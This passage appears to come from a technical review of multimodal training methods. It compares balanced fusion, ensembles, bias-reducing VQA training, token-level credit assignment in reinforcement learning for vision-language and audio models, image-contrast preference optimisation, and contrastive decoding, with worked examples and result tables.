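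Wei and colleagues base their objection to balanced training on the inverse-variance rule. Their method estimates each input's uncertainty from the spread of its predicted probabilities, then boosts the gradient of whichever encoder the network relies on less than it should under that rule. On AVE, a set of clips showing 28 kinds of event, the network ended up relying on sound about three times as much as on video.

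The derivation is only a rough guide to training because it sets the weights of finished predictions, whereas the method changes how fast encoders learn. It also assumes that confident predictions are reliable, but a network that has memorised its training data can be confident and wrong.

AVE is where their case against balance is strongest, because sound alone scores 62.2% there and video only 31.4%:

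| Training on AVE | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 66.2% |
| OGM-GE | 65.6% |
| AGM, which also adjusts gradients | 64.5% |
| PMR, which speeds up the slower input | 63.6% |
| MMPareto | 68.2% |
| MLA | 70.9% |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 72.9% |

Three balancing methods did worse than plain fusion, but MMPareto and MLA did better, so the table isn't evidence against balancing in general. The harm is also uncertain, because OGM-GE and PMR did slightly better than plain fusion on AVE in the staged-training study.

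Part of the new method's gain comes from its extra losses for single inputs, which alone raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 58.8% to 67.2%. Adding the unequal gradients raised it to 74.5%, so they also seem useful, at least on that dataset. A further change that keeps every encoder learning brought accuracy to 76.6%.

### Comparisons with a simple ensemble

CREMA-D appears in most of these papers, but its scores vary greatly between them. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, found that several published results suffer from data leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the training. They created a clean split and retrained the methods with their original code:

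| Source | Plain fusion | OGM-GE | MMPareto | ReconBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 58.8% | 64.3% | 70.2% | – |
| *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* | 60.3% | 74.5% | 68.7% | – |
| *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* | 59.5% | 65.6% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Burenko and Vetrov, clean split | 56.7% | 56.7% | 61.2% | 61.7% |

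On the clean split, OGM-GE gained nothing over plain fusion, and MMPareto and ReconBoost gained about 5 points. The best balancing method, AUG, reached 65.0%. A much simpler system, which averaged the class scores of separately trained sound and video networks, reached 71.1% with the same number of encoder parameters as the fusion networks. Two video networks scored 62.8% and two sound networks 58.2%, so the gain didn't come merely from using two networks.

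The advantage was larger in an artificial test built from CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes. Each example paired two different photos of the same class. The first always came from a pool of 5% of the training photos, and the second from the other 95%. Plain fusion scored 34.0%, and the average of two separate networks scored 74.1%. The encoder for the larger pool reached only 18.9% inside the fusion network, compared with 76.3% when trained alone. A network can quickly memorise a small pool of repeated photos, which would leave the other encoder with little training signal.

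Two networks trained on the larger pool did better still, at 78.5%. With four or more networks, however, a mixture that included networks trained on the smaller pool beat using only networks trained on the larger one. As in the sensor example, the weaker input helped only when it had a small share.

Ensembles did not always beat fusion. On a sarcasm dataset where the encoders were already pretrained, a pair of separate networks only matched the best fusion methods. On Hateful Memes, fusion beat the ensembles, as one would expect if some examples need the image and caption together. But fusion's score of 72.4% was only 1.1 points above text alone, and Burenko and Vetrov caution that the image encoder may have helped by regularising the text encoder rather than by contributing information.

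## Training vision-language models to use the image

Many rebalancing methods give each input its own classifier. This works badly when one input is a question, because a photo has no correct answer without the question. Methods for visual question answering instead estimate how well the question's wording alone predicts the answer, then reduce how much the full model can gain by learning that link.

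### Training beside a question-only model

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, add a question-only branch to the model during training. The branch produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every possible answer. The model multiplies its own scores by the mask before computing the loss:

loss = −log of the probability that softmax(scores × mask) gives to the correct answer

Their example is a question about the colour of a banana. Most bananas in the training set are yellow, so the mask favours "yellow". When the photo shows a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. When the banana is green, the probability of "green" falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Green bananas therefore count for more in training. A separate loss trains the branch to answer from the question,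 and the researchers discard the branch after training.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the question-only model first and then freeze it. During training they combine the two models by multiplication:

combined probability ∝ full model's probability × question-only model's probability

Suppose 80% of bananas are yellow and 20% are green, and the full model starts at 50% for each. In ordinary training, each yellow banana pushes the score for "yellow" up by 0.5 and each green one pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 towards "yellow", whatever the photo shows. With a frozen question-only model that already predicts 80% yellow, the pushes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. This is a deliberate use of gradient starvation, because the frozen model leaves no error from which the full model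 could learn the language prior. The full model can then lower the loss only by using features of the photo.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this method shrinks the effective training set, because the full model learns little from examples that the question-only model already answers correctly.

On VQA-CP v2, where answers common in training are often wrong at test time, multiplying the main model's predictions by those of a question-only model raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. A version that learns how much weight to give the question-only model on each example reached 48.7%. Adding a penalty that keeps this weight from falling to zero raised accuracy to 52.1%, but the researchers tuned the penalty's strength on the test set. RUBi raised accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1%, but lowered it by 1.9 points on the ordinary VQA v2 dataset.

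### High scores without looking

Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a method can score well on VQA-CP by exploiting how the test was built. For a given type of question, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. They wrote a program that counts the training answers for each question type and guesses answers in inverse proportion to their frequency. The program ignores the image and uses only the first few words of the question.

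The table gives accuracy on the three kinds of VQA-CP question, and on 8,000 questions held out from the training set:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Inverted guessing | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary model, top answer deleted | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| Random-image penalty, weak | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
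| Random-image penalty, strong | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

The random-image penalty pairs each question with an unrelated photo and trains the model to give the correct answer a low probability for that pair. With the penalty at full strength, the model scored 55.4% overall, higher than any published method in the comparison, but it lost more than 10 points on the held-out questions. Researchers usually checked for such losses by retraining on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced. In that check, the model lost less than 3 points.

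Most of RUBi's gain came from the kinds of question that a model can get right by guessing. It raised accuracy from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but left it at 43.2% on the rest. On those remaining questions, it raised accuracy by 11 points in a second network and lowered it by 6 in a third. RUBi may therefore help some networks use the photo, but its overall score isn't evidence that it does. The weak random-image penalty is a little more promising, since it gained 2 points on the remaining questions and lost about 2 on held-out questions of the same kind.

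### Why rewarding the final answer rewards shortcuts

Developers now often finish training a vision-language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct responses more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

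Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage. Suppose a model writes four responses to a question about two photos. The first compares the photos and is right, the second uses only one photo and is also right, and the other two are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so both correct responses get an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the shortcut of using only one photo as much as it reinforces comparing them.

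*Same Reward, Different Skills* tested how much a model can gain from such training without images. The researchers trained a model on geometry questions with every diagram replaced by a plain grey canvas, then tested it on questions with real diagrams. A version with 3 billion parameters gained 12.5 points, compared with 23.8 after training on real diagrams. A version with 7 billion parameters gained 78% as much as it did from training on real diagrams. Learning the answer format can't explain all of this, because the smaller model recovered a similar share of the gain on questions it had already answered in a readable form.

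Training on real images does not guarantee that a model gets better at reading them either. In two longer runs on real diagrams, which also updated the vision encoder, geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

The same researchers then kept the algorithm but changed the questions. They generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Many plots came in pairs with the same question but different answers, so the wording did not reveal the answer. Accuracy on crowded new plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, and training on grey canvases produced almost none of the gain. Adding a caption that answered the training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even with the images still present. This is strong evidence that the model learned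 from the images. However, a program can generate such pairs far more easily for plots than for photos.

### Crediting tokens that need several images

Cho and colleagues, who audited the multi-image benchmarks, leave the reward alone and change how training divides it among tokens. Their method, cross-image credit assignment (CICA), runs the model on the response again with one image visible at a time. For each token it computes

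contrast = log p(token | all images) − log p(token | best single image)

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the response so far. The best single image is the one that makes that token most likely. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with all the images and 0.5 with the best one, its contrast is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. If the best single image gives only 0.2, the contrast is 1.10.

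The contrast then sets a weight on the token's advantage:

h = tanh((contrast − average contrast) / τ)

weight = 1 + β × ½ (h − average h)

The experiments used τ = 0.5 and, after a gradual start, β = 0.95. In a response with only those two tokens, the weights would be 0.66 and 1.34, so the second token would get about twice as much of the credit for a correct answer or the penalty for a wrong one.

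Cho's team trained three models on 49,105 multi-image questions and compared CICA with five other objectives on the same data. GRPO and DAPO are general algorithms. APPO and VGPO favour tokens that draw on visual evidence, while *CFPO* (2026) pushes the model away from the predictions it makes when key visual cues are missing. On ASTERISM, their benchmark of questions that need several images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.7 before this training, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking 58.7 and Qwen3.5-9B 65.7. The table shows how many points each objective added or took away:

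| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.0 |
| DAPO | +2.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| APPO | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| VGPO | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| *CFPO* | +2.9 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| CICA | +6.0 | +2.6 | +4.9 |

CICA gained more than twice as much as any other objective on every model. Its extra passes take about 9% of a training step on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and add no overhead at inference. Scores on ten single-image benchmarks stayed the same or rose.

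The team also tested whether the models had become better at combining images. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CICA's lead over GRPO was 5.0 points larger with all the images visible than with one. Shuffling the contrasts among tokens removed the benefit, lowering the ASTERISM score from 46.7 to 41.3. A version that compared each token with a text-only prediction, instead of the prediction from the best single image, also credited tokens that one image explains. It still scored 44.4, but its lead over GRPO was only 0.8 points larger with all the images visible than with one. When models trained with CICA answered wrongly, they repeated the answer they had given with one image less often than models trained with GRPO did, by up to 7.7 percentage points. Together, these tests are much better evidence of image use than the benchmark score alone.

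However, the contrast can miss some good reasoning. Suppose a response says that the first photo contains three birds, the second contains four, and the total is seven. The first photo explains "three", the second explains "four", and the earlier text explains "seven". All three contrasts could be close to zero, so CICA would treat this response much as GRPO does, even though it uses both photos correctly.

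### Crediting tokens that need the sound

Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, apply a similar idea to questions about recordings. Their method, modality-aware policy optimization (MAPO), compares the model's uncertainty about each token with and without the sound:

Δh = H(token | text) − H(token | text and sound)

If four instruments seem equally likely from the text and the sound rules out all but one, Δh is 2 bits. For a word such as "the", Δh is usually near zero. MAPO gives more weight to tokens with a large positive or negative Δh, up to a cap.

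Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, not which answer it favours. If the model predicts "piano" with 90% confidence from the text alone and "violin" with 90% confidence when the sound is added, Δh can be zero even though the sound changed the answer. A likelihood comparison like CICA's would detect the change. During training, the text-only prediction came from a frozen copy of the starting model, so Δh also partly reflects what the trained model has learned since then.

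The second part of MAPO penalises low attention to the sound. The penalty applies to content words and can be stronger when the answer is wrong. It grows towards the end of a response because attention to the sound declined as responses grew longer, which the team calls late-stage modality collapse. Some decline is harmless, because by then the response has described much of what the recording contains. When the researchers gave the original model the first quarter of its own response and removed the sound, accuracy fell by 17 points. When they gave it the first half, accuracy fell by 6 points, so the sound still mattered later in the response, but less.

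MAPO averaged 73.3% across four audio benchmarks, compared with 71.0% for GRPO. In smaller experiments that trained only a few added weights, GRPO averaged 69.5%. Token weighting raised this to 70.5%, and the attention penalty raised it further to 71.4%. The penalty needs careful tuning because its strongest setting lowered training accuracy from 79.0% to 74.2% and made responses about a quarter longer.

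Higher attention to the sound is not independent evidence of success, because training directly rewards it. The team therefore replaced the sound with silence or another recording, or removed it. The table shows accuracy on groups of 200 questions, with MAPO first and GRPO second. The "sound needed" groups contain questions that the original model got wrong without sound:

| Questions | Original sound | Silence | Another recording | Text only |
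|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, random | 71.5 / 70.0 | 45.5 / 46.0 | 41.0 / 43.5 | 47.0 / 52.0 |
| MMAU, sound needed | 67.0 / 60.0 | 17.0 / 21.0 | 27.0 / 30.0 | 12.0 / 20.0 |
| MMSU, random | 68.0 / 60.0 | 36.0 / 37.5 | 35.5 / 34.5 | 35.5 / 37.0 |
| MMSU, sound needed | 47.0 / 44.0 | 25.0 / 26.0 | 23.0 / 23.0 | 5.0 / 9.0 |

MAPO lost more accuracy than GRPO in every comparison, so its answers depend more on the sound. Part of the difference comes from MAPO guessing worse without sound, which is no benefit in itself. In the second row, MAPO's text-only drop is 15 points larger than GRPO's; 8 of those points come from its lower accuracy without sound and 7 from its higher accuracy with sound. In the first row, MAPO's accuracy with sound is only 1.5 points higher than GRPO's, a difference of three questions.

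### Preference pairs that differ only in the image

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to a frozen copy of the model. *mDPO* (2024) points out that a vision-language model can learn such preferences from the text and still ignore the image. It adds a comparison in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out this kind of objective, which for one pair of images comes to

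loss = −log σ(β [r(right image) − r(wrong image)])

where r is the logarithm of the answer's probability divided by its probability under the frozen copy.

Suppose the frozen copy gives "green" a probability of 0.2 for both a green and a yellow banana, and β is 1. If training raises this to 0.4 for both photos, the two values of r are equal and the loss stays at 0.69. If the probability becomes 0.4 for the green banana and 0.1 for the yellow one, the loss falls to 0.22. A model that ignores the image can't lower this loss, because it gives "green" the same probability for both photos.

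The choice of wrong image determines what the model has to notice. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) makes wrong images by adding heavy noise to the originals, and a model might tell the two apart by the noise alone. *Learning More from Less* (2026) pairs a chart with an altered chart that has a different answer, so the model has to read the relevant detail. The main drawback is the time it takes to prepare the images. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* also enhances the preferred images, which took a few hours for 8,000 examples.

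*mDPO* illustrates the benefit with Bunny, a vision-language model. After standard DPO, Bunny often accepted a false description in the question. After training with the image comparison, it used the image to identify the false premise. Such examples suggest that the model uses the image better, but only a test on many held-out image pairs can show how often its answers follow the image.

### Rewarding answers that change under masking

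A reward can also depend directly on whether the image affects the model's response. *VisualFLIP* (2026) describes an exploratory method that hides the part of the image needed for the answer and reruns the model on the same response. The method adds up how much the prediction for each token changes, ranks the responses to the same question by this total, and adds a bonus based on rank to the reward for a correct answer.

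On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method beat training on accuracy alone on both of the benchmark's measures in three of four categories. It requires an extra pass for each response and a box around the critical region of every training image. Because the method rewards sensitivity to masking, some of the increase in that sensitivity is expected, and higher accuracy on intact images would be more informative.

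The bonus also tends to favour longer responses if it is summed over tokens, and it can reward wrong answers, since a large change doesn't mean that the original answer was right. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) avoids this second problem by rewarding visual attention only in correct responses. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) encourages the model to react to masking but not to mild disturbances of the image, which discourages general instability.

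Cho's comparison includes a separate test of a related method, *CFPO*, which helped one model, barely changed another and made the third worse. A model can satisfy this kind of objective by depending on just one image, so the objective may do little for questions that need several images.

### Subtracting the text-only prediction

Contrastive decoding changes how a finished model chooses its words and needs no training. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the image and one without, and scores each possible token by

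(1 + α) log p(token | image, text) − α log p(token | text)

Given a photo of a blue banana, a model might assign "yellow" a probability of 0.5 and "blue" 0.4. From the text alone, it might assign them 0.9 and 0.01. With α = 1, the scores are proportional to 0.5²/0.9 = 0.28 for "yellow" and 0.4²/0.01 = 16 for "blue", so the answer changes to "blue".

The same subtraction can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the model sees a yellow banana in bluish light and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.85 and "blue" 0.12. After subtraction, their scores are 0.80 and 1.44, so the model answers "blue". One safeguard is to consider only tokens whose probability with the image is at least some fraction of the top token's, such as a fifth. This rules out "blue" for the yellow banana but keeps it for the blue one.

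The second prediction roughly doubles the computation for each generated token. A higher score after subtraction can also be misleading, because penalising the usual answer helps on any test where that answer tends to be wrong. Teney's team raised yes-or-no accuracy on VQA-CP from 43% to 82% just by deleting the model's top-ranked answer. A fair evaluation therefore has to include ordinary images, for which the language prior is usually right.

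Subtraction can amplify only the visual evidence that reaches the model's output. It might help with the blue banana, where the colour competes with general knowledge in the final scores, but it can't help much when the evidence never reaches the answer position, as Zhang found when models had to match corresponding parts of different objects.
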